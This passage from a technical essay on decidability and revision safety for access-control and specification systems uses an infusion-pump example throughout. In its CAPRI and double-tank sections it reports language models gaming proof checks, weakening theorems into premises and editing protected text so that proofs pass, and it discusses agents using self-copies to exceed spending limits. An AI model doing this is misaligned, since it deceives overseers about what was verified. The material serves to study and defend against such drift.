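### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The Turing-machine construction relies on unlimited creation of subjects, commands that make several changes at once, and tests that link several cells. A designer can try to make safety decidable by disallowing one of these.

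Harrison and colleagues showed that it is enough to limit each command to a single operation. Such a command can't create a subject and also give it rights, so new subjects all start out alike and one can stand in for the rest. This puts a bound on the length of the shortest leak, roughly

(number of rights) × (subjects + 1) × (objects + 1).

With 5 rights, 9 subjects and 19 objects, that is about 1,000 steps. If the commands are part of the input, deciding whether a leak is possible is NP-complete.

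Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof wrongly assumed that deleting a right never helps cause a leak. Under the 1976 definition, a right also leaks if a subject loses it and gets it back, so a deletion can be a necessary step. Their corrected proof allows slightly longer sequences and reaches the same conclusion. They also argue for a definition that counts a right as leaked only if it ends up somewhere it wasn't at the start. That definition suits the hospital better, since nobody is harmed if the committee suspends the dose checker for maintenance and then reinstates it.

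Single-operation rules are too weak for most purposes. Even creating a file takes two operations, because the rule must also make the creator its owner. The pump's Raise rule needs two, one to change the limit and one to record who approved it.

If commands may make several changes but can't create anything, the number of states is finite and deciding safety is PSPACE-complete. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied an American standard for access control, limiting each command to a single operation and the possible users, resources and attributes to a finite set. Under these restrictions, deciding that a system is safe is coNP-complete. Anyone can demonstrate a leak by listing the commands that cause it, but a proof that no leak exists may have to be very long.

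Mutually exclusive roles slow down the algorithm that Tan and colleagues propose, because it goes through the largest combinations of assignments that the rules allow together. If each of 20 employees can be only one of proposer, approver and auditor, there are 3²⁰ such combinations, about 3.5 billion. A hospital would separate those duties to make its revision process safer, but doing so makes the process slower to check with this algorithm.

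Forbidding deletion is not enough to make safety decidable. Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo on systems in which nobody can delete a right, subject or object. Safety remains undecidable in these systems even if each command tests for only two rights, but becomes decidable if each command makes only one test.

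The take-grant model, which Bishop describes in detail, fixes the rules and lets only the participants and their connections vary. A subject with a "take" right over something can copy any of that thing's rights. A subject with a "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects and remove their own rights. Even though subjects can create without limit, a program can decide whether a participant can ever acquire a particular right, and the time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph of participants and connections. If the subjects cooperate, the program only has to check whether a chain of take and grant links connects the participant to another that has the right.

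The direction of the links makes no difference, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the dose checker may approve limits, and the controller has a grant right over the checker so that it can share access to sensor data. The controller appears able only to give, but with the checker's cooperation it can also receive:

1. The controller creates a file, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The controller gives the checker the grant right over the file.
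3. The checker gives the file its right to approve limits.
4. The controller takes that right from the file.

The linear-time test would find this route, which a reviewer would miss by looking only at whether the checker had a grant right over the controller.

These efficiently decidable cases cover more real systems than the 1976 theorem might suggest. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2005) calls it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their resources. It gives an algorithm that decides safety for a well-known scheme of this kind, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input's size.

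### Roles that may not grow or shrink

A hospital usually controls some parts of its policy and leaves others to departments or suppliers. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) analyses this situation by modelling a policy as a set of statements about who belongs to which role. A statement can name a member, include everyone in another role, include everyone who is in both of two roles, or include everyone in the roles that members of some role define, which allows chains of delegation. A restriction rule lists the roles that may not grow, meaning nobody may add statements defining them, and the roles that may not shrink, meaning nobody may remove such statements. All other changes are allowed.

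For the pump, a policy could contain this statement:

approver ← delegate ∩ certified.

A program is an approver if the committee has named it as a delegate and the pharmacy has certified it. Suppose the hospital forbids any change to this definition, but the committee can change its list of delegates and the pharmacy can change its list of certified programs.

In this language, an extra statement can add members to a role but never remove any. Li and colleagues can therefore answer most questions with two calculations. They remove every removable statement to find who will always be an approver, and add every permitted statement to find who could become one. There may be infinitely many permitted statements, but a finite logic program can replace them. Each calculation takes time at most proportional to the cube of the policy's size.

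For the pump, the second calculation shows that the controller could become an approver, because the committee could name it and the pharmacy could certify it. If the controller is on neither list and the hospital stops either list from growing, the controller can never qualify.

It is harder to decide whether one role will always contain another, for example whether every approver will always be certified. Adding a statement might enlarge either role, so the two extremes no longer settle the matter. In this case the answer is yes, because the definition of "approver" requires certification and can't change. In general, the cost depends on the kinds of statement the policy uses:

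| Statements allowed | Cost of deciding whether one role always contains another |
|---|---|
| Named members and whole roles | Polynomial time |
| Also the overlap of two roles | coNP-complete |
| Also roles defined by another role's members, but not overlaps | PSPACE-complete |
| All of these | Decidable, in coNEXP |

The efficient methods also require restrictions that don't depend on what the current policy contains. The hospital therefore couldn't express a rule that the list of delegates may grow only while an auditor is in post, or the Raise rule, under which the right to change the limit depends on the current list. Li and colleagues' analysis would show who might become an approver, but the hospital would need another method to find what those approvers could do to the limit.

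*Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) presents a method for analysing policies in which administrators may assign roles under stated conditions. The method searches backwards from the bad state. For the pump, the last step must be the controller raising its limit, so the controller was already an approver. Some other approver must have added it, and that could be any program the committee had appointed. The reasoning is the same whether the hospital has two programs or two thousand, so the search doesn't need to list them. Such questions are undecidable in general, so this method also needs restrictions on the rules.

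### Proving safety with an invariant

If the hospital needs rules that fall outside all the decidable cases, it can still prove that its own rules are safe. To do so, it needs a condition I with three properties:

- S0 satisfies I.
- If a version satisfies I, so does every version that a single permitted revision can produce from it.
- No version that satisfies I is unsafe.

Induction on the number of revisions shows that every reachable version satisfies I, so none is unsafe. The proof requires checking each rule only once, even if infinitely many versions are reachable. Lanotte's protected core is an invariant of this kind.

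In a small example from Tripunitara and Li, users can create any number of other users and files, and can pass on the right to read a file if they own it and already have that right. At the start, nobody has a read right. Every command preserves this condition, so it always holds. The proof takes only two sentences, even though the commands create subjects freely and carry out several operations at once, features that are enough to make the general problem undecidable.

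For the pump, the obvious condition to try is "the controller did not approve the current limit", but Raise can break it when applied to a version in which the limit is 10 and the controller is already an approver. S0 satisfies the condition, and Delegate preserves it because adding an approver doesn't change the limit.

The usual remedy is to strengthen the condition: "the controller is not an approver and did not approve the current limit". Raise now preserves it, since only approvers can raise the limit. But Delegate breaks it, because the dose checker can add the controller. Strengthening the condition further can't help, because the rules really do permit the bad sequence. The hospital has to change a rule, for example by replacing Delegate with this one:

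- **Restricted delegation:** only the committee may add a program to the approvers, and it may never add the controller.

Now both rules preserve the strengthened condition, which completes the proof. The assumption that the committee will never appoint the controller is no longer needed, because the rule forbids that appointment. The proof holds as long as these rules stay in force, and changing them would require a new proof.

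If the rules are safe, a suitable condition always exists, namely "this version is reachable from S0", but there may be no way to check it. No program can find a checkable condition for every safe set of rules. If one could, running it alongside a search for bad sequences would decide the question that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable.

### Copies and replacements of the controller

The restricted rule refers to "the controller" as if there could be only one. If the controller can install a copy of itself under another name, the committee might appoint the copy without realising it is a copy. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, address this problem for AI agents that rewrite, copy and replace themselves. They require independent parties to vouch for a new version of an agent before it can take over. Independence depends on who ultimately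 controls each party, so certifiers controlled by the candidate don't count, even if they have different names.

The hospital could likewise forbid the committee from appointing any program under the same control as the pump's controller. The invariant would become "no approver is under the same control as the controller". The record of who controls what would have to be correct and current. If the controller's supplier bought the company that makes the dose checker, the invariant would fail without any revision. Zhu and Wang's proofs rest on a similar assumption, and their prototype takes the record as given.

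Copies can also exceed a limit together even if each one respects it. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent that may spend 100 units has two successors that each stay within the original limit but can together spend 200. Similarly, if the hospital replaced one pump with two on the same patient, each with a limit of 10 ml/h, the patient could receive 20 ml/h. An invariant about each pump's limit would not prevent this, so the invariant has to cover the total for all pumps connected to one patient. A replacement rule preserves that invariant if the new pumps share the old allowance instead of each receiving the full amount.

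### What the stricter delegation rule forbids

The restricted rule blocks the bad sequence but also some useful ones. If the dose checker fails at night, it can't hand over to a backup program, and approvals have to wait for the committee. If the controller's supplier also makes the best dose checker, the hospital can't use it under the version of the rule based on common control.

The hospital can recover some of this flexibility without losing the proof. For example, the committee could approve a list of backup programs in advance and let the dose checker appoint any of them. The new rule preserves the invariant as long as every program on the list is independent of the controller.

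Proving that a rule prevents harm doesn't show that it still allows useful sequences of actions. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, treat these as separate properties of a change to an AI agent's permissions, and show that even widening a permission can block legitimate work. In their example, an agent may delete objects A and B once each. Its first permission covers one deletion of B, its second covers one deletion of A, and the system always uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A a second time, which the task forbids.

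Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that the old permissions allowed still works under the new ones. On 51 test revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved every such sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. In another test, an agent had to send a report exactly once. Raising its quota preserved every old sequence, so the check passed, but the agent could then send the report twice.

The hospital therefore has to check both that the rules block unsafe sequences of changes and that they still allow the ones it needs. Before adopting the stricter delegation rule, it can list the sequences it wants to keep, such as a backup checker taking over during the night, and search for each one under the new rules. It should also check that the committee can still lower the limit in every reachable version, since a sequence that leaves nobody able to lower it could be as dangerous as one that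 lets the controller raise it.

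## Revisions that change what a specification means

Comparing two versions, or searching through the revisions that follow from S0, gives the right answer only if the terms in the specification keep their meanings. If a term's meaning changes, a version can become looser even though its formulas stay the same.

### A new meaning for "blood pressure"

S0 requires the pump to stop within 5 seconds when the patient's blood pressure falls below 60 mmHg. Suppose a glossary attached to S0 defines blood pressure as the pressure that a cuff on the patient's arm would show. The hospital then buys an AI model that predicts pressure from the pulse signal, and somebody changes the glossary entry to "the pressure that the model predicts". The wording of the stopping rule stays the same, but if the cuff would show 55 and the model predicts 63, the pump may now keep running, which S0 forbade.

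A solver that receives only the two formulas treats "pressure" as the same variable in both and reports that the versions are equivalent. To compare them correctly, it also needs the definitions, so that each behaviour records both the cuff pressure c and the prediction p. The old rule is then "if c < 60, stop" and the new one is "if p < 60, stop". In general the two rules are incomparable, because the new rule also forbids running when c is 64 and p is 58. If the prediction is never lower than the cuff pressure, the revision only loosens the rule.

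The revision also makes verification easier. Under S0, the controller had to stop the pump at any reading below 62, to allow for a sensor error of 2 mmHg. Under the new definition, the controller has direct access to the quantity in the rule, so it needs no margin for error. The prediction may still be wrong about the patient, but that error no longer affects the proof.

The hospital can repair the rule if it knows that the prediction p is never more than 10 mmHg above the cuff pressure c. Then p is below 70 whenever c is below 60, so the rule "if p < 70, stop" covers every case that S0 covered. However, the pump will sometimes stop for patients who don't need it to. The 10 mmHg limit has to hold for every patient, since an average error of 10 would still allow larger errors for some.

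A definition is one of three things that can change the effect of a formula from outside it:

| What changes | Example | What the pump may then do |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | "Blood pressure" comes to mean a prediction. | Keep running at a cuff pressure of 55 |
| An assumption | The proof assumes that pressure never falls by more than 1 mmHg per second. | Keep running when a patient's pressure collapses faster than that |
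| The world model | The motor stops instantly in the model, but really takes 3 seconds. | Receive the stop command after 4 seconds and deliver the drug until the seventh |

Comparing assume-guarantee contracts catches an added assumption if it appears in the specification, but not if it appears only among the premises of the theorem the verifier proves.

### The double-tank study

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, found changed definitions and added assumptions in their own proof about a pair of water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, which drains away. A controller measures the levels at regular intervals and adjusts the pump to keep the lower tank near a target level. The researchers wanted to prove four requirements:

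- Both levels stay within their limits.
- After the target changes, the system settles near it within a fixed time.
- The system stays near the target until the target changes again.
- Over a period of observation, the system behaves acceptably for long enough.

They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They began with nine theories, which are files of definitions, claims and proofs. These set out the vocabulary and the main claims but left ten proofs unfinished. ChatGPT proposed proofs and supporting lemmas, Isabelle checked them, and the developer chose which results to build on. Nothing prevented changes to the definitions and claims around each proof. The archive holds 59 distinct states of the project, 23 stable and 36 broken.

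The project grew to sixteen theories and about 6,250 lines. Isabelle accepted all of it, and it contained no skipped proofs or added axioms.

The researchers then compared it with the original outline, which had 100 named declarations. They kept a separate record of the 295 names added later. Programs listed the declarations and suggested matches between the old and new ones. People inspected every match that wasn't identical and every renamed, split or merged declaration, and recorded the kind of change and the reason for it. Apart from changes in presentation, the formal content of 84 of the original 100 declarations stayed the same and that of the other 16 changed.

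| Part of the development | Changed declarations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders and reorganised definitions | 4 | Supplies meanings that the outline had left open |
| The tanks and the assumptions about them | 4 | Makes the argument sounder but restricts it to fewer cases |
| The safety limit | 6 | Counts a completely full tank as safe and restricts the safety requirement to non-negative times |
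| The final claims | 2 | Turns three of the four requirements into premises |

Some of these changes were necessary, since a placeholder eventually needs a definition. The change to the safety limit was harder to defend. The outline required each level to stay below the tank's capacity (<), while the later version let it equal the capacity (≤). The monitor would then report a completely full tank as safe, which leaves no margin for a disturbance or a measurement error.

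The change to the main theorem was worse. In simplified form, the outline promised:

valid parameters and a valid run ⇒ safety, settling, tracking and availability.

The later version proved:

valid parameters, settling, tracking and availability ⇒ safety, settling, tracking and availability.

The second theorem is true, but three of its four conclusions only repeat its premises. The project still published it with "end-to-end assurance" in its name, so a reader could easily have believed that it proved all four requirements.

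The definition of a valid run had a subtler fault. It required only that the system could reach each state in the run, not that it could pass through the states in that order. A film spliced together from several days' recordings of the tanks would therefore count as one valid run.

The audit's classification of the changes depends on the researchers' judgement. A co-author re-examined all 16, but no outsider reviewed the classification. The count also gives every declaration equal weight, although the final theorem matters far more than most. People working without a language model also weaken theorems to complete a proof. Because the study follows a single project without a comparison group, it doesn't show how much of the drift came from the model.

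### Edit contracts

Woodcock and colleagues' remedy is a tool called CAPRI, which treats the language model as untrusted. For each task, the developer writes an edit contract C that lists the parts of the repository the model may change. If R is the original repository and R′ the proposed one, the rule is

Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) ∧ Conforms(R, R′, C).

Build(R′) is true if Isabelle accepts the new repository. Conforms(R, R′, C) is true if the two repositories differ only where the contract permits. A separate program checks this. When the contract authorises the repair of a single proof, the program requires that

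- all text outside that proof is unchanged, byte for byte;
- the theorem is still there;
- the new text contains no forbidden commands, such as "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof.

Build is a condition on one version of the repository, while Conforms compares two. Isabelle can't detect an unauthorised change, however well it checks proofs, because it never compares the new repository with the old one.

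*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested a proof-repair tool on twelve failed proofs, using a GPT-5.6 model in 180 runs. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but in six of these the model had changed protected text. In one case it had added the statement it was supposed to prove as an assumption, and in the other five it had deleted text around the proof. All six came from setups that let the model try repeatedly and edit the whole file. The model made no unauthorised changes when it could return only the proof. That setup produced a valid repair in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 31 of 36 in the corresponding whole-file setup. The tasks came from the researchers' own projects, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

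The researchers then rebuilt the double-tank proof under edit contracts, starting from the nine original theories and reusing mathematics from the larger version. Each accepted state became the protected baseline for the next task. If a proof needed a change to a definition or a claim, the developer had to approve a wider contract that named the change. The contract for the last task, for instance, permitted edits to four files. On 31 July 2026, the rebuilt version passed both checks with all ten proofs complete.

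The new main theorem derives the four requirements from the definition of a valid run instead of assuming them. But that definition has its own clauses about safety and tracking, and nobody has yet proved that the modelled tanks and controller produce only valid runs, so the four requirements remain unproved for the system itself. Woodcock and colleagues recorded this missing proof as a separate, numbered task.

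### Meaning inside an authorised region

The checker compares text, so it can't distinguish good edits from bad ones inside the region that a contract opens. If a contract authorises a new glossary entry for blood pressure, the checker would accept either "the pressure that the model predicts" or a more careful definition. The new entry also changes the meaning of every protected rule that mentions blood pressure, even though those rules are outside the region and their text stays the same.

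A contract that protects the stopping rule should therefore protect every definition the rule depends on, directly or indirectly. A program can list these definitions, but they ultimately rely on terms that the formal text leaves undefined, such as "the signal on input 3". A technician can change what that term refers to by plugging in a different cable.

Someone also has to review authorised changes for their meaning. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes automated checks for a related task, translating informal mathematics into Lean. One language model compares the formal statement with the informal one. Another reads only the formal statement and its definitions, without comments, and translates them into plain English for a second comparison. The checks also include numerical tests and a test for vacuously true statements. A failure at any stage blocks automatic acceptance, because no single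 check is enough. For the pump, the plain-English version would be "the pump stops when the predicted pressure falls below 60", and a committee member might notice the word "predicted".

Sometimes the specification is wrong, and an AI prover needs a way to report that. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), scripts prevent the prover from editing the system's specification or adding assumptions that would make a proof trivial, but the prover can claim that a property is unprovable. A second AI agent, starting without the prover's context, reviews the claim. In one run, the reviewer rejected the claim and the prover then proved the property.

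### Comparing specifications across two world models

A new world model can change many terms at once, or remove them. As with a smart contract that stores its data in a new form, the governor then needs a translation φ from the new model's states to the old model's. Applied to every state in a run, φ translates the whole run. A new specification S1 is at least as tight as S0 if

φ(r) ∈ S0 for every run r ∈ S1.

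Software engineers use the same idea in data refinement, in which they replace the way a program represents its state but preserve the behaviour its users rely on. If each specification consists of permitted initial states and permitted steps, two conditions are enough:

- φ turns every initial state that S1 permits into one that S0 permits.
- Whenever S1 permits a step from t to t′, S0 permits the step from φ(t) to φ(t′).

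Every run that S1 allows translates into one that S0 allows, by induction on the length of the run. The pump's 5-second deadline fits this form if the state includes a timer.

Compiler proofs also match steps through a translation. In the simplest kind, as Paraskevopoulou (2026) explains in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, each step of the source program must correspond to one or more steps of the compiled program. This can fail for harmless reasons, such as different variable names in the compiled program. The proof then needs a more flexible notion of matching. A failed match therefore doesn't prove that a new specification is looser.

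### Where the translation comes from

People usually write φ by hand. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to compute it. The paper considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of a world model that the agent later replaces. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms. If U assigns a value to each old state, the agent can assign U(φ(t)) to each new state t.

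De Blanc's method looks for a map φ, and a second map in the other direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. To test a candidate pair, a program translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It then does the same in reverse, and also compares the two models' predicted sensor readings.

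In the paper's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five squares. The best of ten searches matched each end with the corresponding end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. This search split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal carries over because only the right-hand square has value.

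A safety rule may not carry over so neatly. If the old rule had forbidden the second square, the new middle square would violate it with a probability of about one half, and a cautious governor would have to forbid that square too. Comparing the two models also cannot reveal what the author of a rule meant. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square in the short corridor but different squares in the long one, so somebody has to decide which of them the rule was about.

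De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, but the hospital's revision replaces the sensor.

An exact translation may not exist. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear translation from one set of concepts, λ̂, to another, λ, as a linear function Ψ with Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ. Two situations with the same λ̂ must therefore have the same λ. The hospital's prediction fails this requirement if it is 63 both for a patient whose cuff would show 62 and for one whose cuff would show 55. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two models' concepts, but two models can make identical predictions and still have very different internal structures.

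Without an exact translation, the hospital can use a cautious one. If predictions are never more than 10 mmHg too high, φ can map each prediction p to p − 10, the lowest cuff pressure possible. S0's rule then becomes "stop when p is below 70".

The comparison depends on this choice. Suppose an engineer replaces p − 10 with p because a study found that the prediction is right on average. A version that stops the pump only when p is below 60 would then count as equal to S0. The governor must therefore store the translation and the world model with each version, and treat a change to either as a revision. If the hospital replaces its model several times, it has to chain the translations, and their errors can add up like the small numerical changes described earlier. Keeping one of the old cuffs would let the hospital test each new model directly against the terms of S0.

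### Verifying S0 again under the new model

Before the hospital adopts a new world model, it can translate S0 into the new model's terms and verify the current controller against the translation. If the controller fails, either the old proof relied on an assumption that the new model contradicts, or the translation is wrong. Suppose the old model assumed that the motor stops instantly and the new one allows it 3 seconds to stop. A controller that sends the stop command after 4 seconds now fails, and the hospital learns that its pump may never have met S0.

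A pass is weaker evidence because it concerns the current controller, which may be more cautious than the new specification requires. The next controller could use all the freedom that S1 allows, so the governor still has to compare S1 with S0. The controller also passes the stopping rule automatically if the pressure never falls below 60 in the new model, so the hospital should ask the verifier to produce at least one run in which it does. Finally, S0 can't protect patients from a danger that its authors didn't know about, such as air in the line, even if the new model includes it.

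### Specifications in prose

All of these comparisons need formulas, but developers of general-purpose AI write most of their rules in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

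*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update also dropped most of the style rules and changed the model's name in the text from "the assistant" to "GPT". The number of edits is a poor guide to how much the rules have changed, since the new name alters a great many sentences but presumably no rules, and the hospital's glossary edit altered a rule without touching its text.

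Each rule in the Model Spec has an authority level. Users and developers can't override root-level rules, but users can explicitly override user-level rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, which seems to loosen it. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but cites the opinion of Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. The new text also seems to tighten the specification through a root-level rule that requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in an apparent test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

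A solver can't settle whether the new version is looser overall, because neither text defines a precise set of allowed behaviours. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it has found ambiguities where reasonable readings lead to different behaviour. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, and he may well be right, but this is one careful reader's opinion.

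Fixed test cases allow a partial comparison. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A language model grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. These scores compare models with the Spec rather than two versions of the Spec with each other. Guo and Wolfe note that older models lose some points because the rules have changed since their training.

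To compare two versions, testers could grade the same responses under both. A response that fails under the old version and passes under the new one would be evidence of a loosening, much like a solver's counterexample. Because the grader can be inconsistent, testers should also grade the responses twice under the same version to see how many verdicts change by chance. They would also need to freeze the test set, since Guo and Wolfe plan to update it along with the Spec.

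If no verdict changed, the testers would have learnt much less. The 596 cases aren't a random sample. If they were, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of all cases had changed. The cases are simple, everyday conversations, with fewer than three per clause on average, and they don't yet cover models that act as agents. Side effects matter most for agents, so the test set would probably miss the change to the rule on side effects.

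*SpecEval* (2025) has denser coverage, with 920 generated test inputs for 46 statements from OpenAI's specification. Testers who generate inputs only from a new version will have none for the rules it dropped, so they should use both the old and new versions. Outsiders often can't tell whether a rule has any test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, which discusses avoiding data destruction but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

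The authority levels are one part of the Model Spec that a program could compare exactly. The program could list every rule whose level had fallen, and a governor could refuse the revision until somebody approved each case. But the program would need to know which old rule corresponds to which new one, and after a reorganisation on this scale, people would have to check those matches by hand, as Woodcock and colleagues did for their 100 declarations.

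## Changing the rules that govern change

The authority levels are part of the Model Spec, so a revision could change them along with the rules they protect. Every meta-specification has this problem. It protects nothing if the people or programs it restrains can revise it freely, but its mistakes are permanent if nobody can revise it. Adding a rule about how the meta-specification may change creates the same problem for that rule, which may need revising too. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable meta-contracts lead to the same regress, since somebody has to decide how a meta-contract may change.

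### Repealing the cap before raising the rate

Suppose the pump's meta-specification has one rule, that the rate limit may never be more than 10% above S0. The hospital keeps this rule in the same file as the specification, and the committee may edit the whole file. A proposal to raise the limit from 10 to 20 ml/h fails, but the committee can reach the same result in two steps:

1. Delete the 10% cap.
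2. Raise the limit to 20 ml/h.

The deletion passes because the rate limit is still 10 ml/h. A solver finds that the old and new specifications allow the same behaviours, and the controller still passes verification. The increase then passes because no cap remains. The governor correctly applies the rules in force both times.

An AI adviser could present the deletion as tidying up, since it changes nothing about the pump. The governor has to compare the meta-specifications themselves to see the loosening. A meta-specification M corresponds to the set of version histories it permits, so M′ is looser than M if it permits a history that M forbids. Deleting the cap permits some histories that contain a limit of 20 ml/h, all of which the cap forbids. A reachability search would also find the two-step route if the hospital includes changes to the revision rules among the steps it searches.

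### Rules outside and inside the specification

One way to close the route is to keep the meta-specification in the governor, outside the file that proposals can change. Lanotte's governor, with its fixed core and envelope, works like this. People can still replace the governor, but doing so ends its guarantees.

In *Cooperative Specification via Composition Control*, Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen (2024) keep the rules for changing a specification inside the specification itself. They consider specifications that several parties write together, for example when organisations exchange medical data. A legal expert might define consent and also state who may add to the definition. Other contributors can then read the specification to see which changes are acceptable, and a rule about changes can refer to the same people and data as the rest of the specification.

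The paper describes this kind of control with triples of contributions ⟨p1, p2, p3⟩, called control triples, which meet three conditions:

- Adding p2 to p1 leaves the specification valid and doesn't change its meaning.
- Adding p3 to p1 leaves the specification valid.
- Adding both p2 and p3 makes it invalid.

So p2 has no effect on what the specification means now. It only blocks p3.

One example uses Datalog, a simple logic language in which a program is a list of facts and if-then rules. The program's meaning is the set of facts that follow from them. In the variant used here, a program is invalid if "error" is one of those facts.

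| Contribution | In Datalog | In English |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | `knows(amy, bob).` | Amy knows Bob. |
| p2 | `error :- knows(X, dan).` | It is an error if anyone knows Dan. |
| p3 | `knows(amy, dan).` | Amy knows Dan. |

The only fact that follows from p1 is that Amy knows Bob, and adding p2 doesn't change that. Adding p3 to p1 alone is allowed, but adding it to p1 and p2 together produces an error. For the pump, p1 could name the dose checker as an approver, p2 could make it an error for the controller to be an approver, and p3 could be an attempt to add the controller as one.

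A later contributor can't delete p2 because contributors can only append. Combining two Datalog programs means taking all the rules of both. In this basic form of the language, an extra rule can add facts but never remove any, so once "error" follows, no further contribution can undo it.

Appending gives less protection in eFLINT, a language for legal and organisational rules, because a later statement can override an earlier one. In Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen's example, Bob writes a duty to obtain people's consent before processing their data. Dan, who contributes last, adds a condition that exempts Dan from the duty, then grants Dan consent on everyone else's behalf. Dan hasn't deleted anything, and the specification is still valid. The proposed extension rejects statements that override earlier ones and lets Bob seal a definition against further conditions. It also records who contributed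 each statement, so Bob can make it an error for anyone to give consent for somebody else. The extension had not been implemented.

Seals need their own rules. In the Datalog version, anyone may seal a type of fact, reserving it for named contributors, as long as nobody else has already contributed a fact of that type. If the pump's controller were a contributor, it could seal a new type, such as "emergency stop", before the hospital used it.

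Rules inside the specification also need something outside it to enforce them. The contributors agree in advance to only append and to keep the specification valid with every addition, but anyone who can edit the file directly can ignore that agreement, so the hospital would still need a governor.

### What can stand at the top

If the highest rule is fixed, the two-step route fails at the first step. The alternatives to a fixed rule are a hierarchy, in which each level governs changes to the level below, and a rule that governs changes to itself.

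Artikis's framework has such a hierarchy. Agents can start a protocol to change their rules, another to change that protocol's rules, and so on. For the pump, a second-level rule could forbid repealing the cap. But if the committee can freely change the second level, it can repeal that rule, then repeal the cap, and then raise the rate. Each extra level adds one step to this process. A finite hierarchy therefore gives lasting protection only if its top level is fixed or restricts its own revision.

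Having two rules govern each other doesn't remove the need for such a top level. Suber's *Conclusions and Explorations* describes the see-saw method, in which legislators use rule A to change rule B, then B to change A, and continue until they get the result they want. Suber argues that they can reach any result this way. For the pump, the committee may need only two steps, using A to weaken B and then the weakened B to repeal A.

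A rule that applies to itself has to protect its own text as well as the cap. If it only forbids repealing the cap, the committee can delete the rule first and then repeal the cap. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* quotes a wording that avoids this: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended".

A less rigid option is to let the meta-specification change but only become tighter:

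Mi+1 ⊆ Mi for every i.

The earlier proof for tighten-only specifications carries over. Whenever the governor admits a version, the resulting history satisfies the meta-specification then in force, Mi. Since Mi ⊆ M0, the history also satisfies M0. If M0 contains the 10% cap, the limit never exceeds 11 ml/h. This condition must also forbid its own repeal, or the committee could repeal it and then loosen the meta-specification. It also has a familiar weakness, because a hostile proposer could freeze the specification for good by tightening the rules until they permit no revisions.

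### Ross's puzzle

Legal theorists have debated whether a rule can authorise its own amendment at all. Alf Ross, a Danish jurist and logician, argued that it can't. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, and Suber, in *Self-Application*, both reconstruct the argument. Suppose that rule N allows changes to a constitution only by procedure Q, and legislators use Q to replace N with N′, which allows changes only by procedure R. Ross's argument then has these steps:

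1. A new rule is valid only if its validity follows logically from existing valid rules and the facts.
2. N is valid, so the constitution may change by Q and in no other way.
3. The legislators adopted N′ by Q.
4. If N′ is valid, the constitution may change by R and in no other way.
5. The conclusion that N′ is valid therefore contradicts N, which is one of the premises used to derive it.
6. Consistent premises can't entail a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so N can't make N′ valid.

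Many people object that N and N′ are never in force together. Ratti attributes a precise version to Bulygin, in which "the constitution" means one set of rules in N and a later set in N′, so the two rules don't contradict each other. Ratti points out that this assumes N′ has replaced N. If the amendment doesn't repeal N and no general rule gives priority to later laws, both rules belong to the new constitution and conflict. According to Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), Ross answered the objection differently, holding that keeping the rules apart in time prevents a conflict between laws in force but leaves the logical contradiction between premise and conclusion. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) argues that the difficulty lies in the logic, because a self-referring amendment rule in effect describes a change over time, which basic first-order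 logic cannot express.

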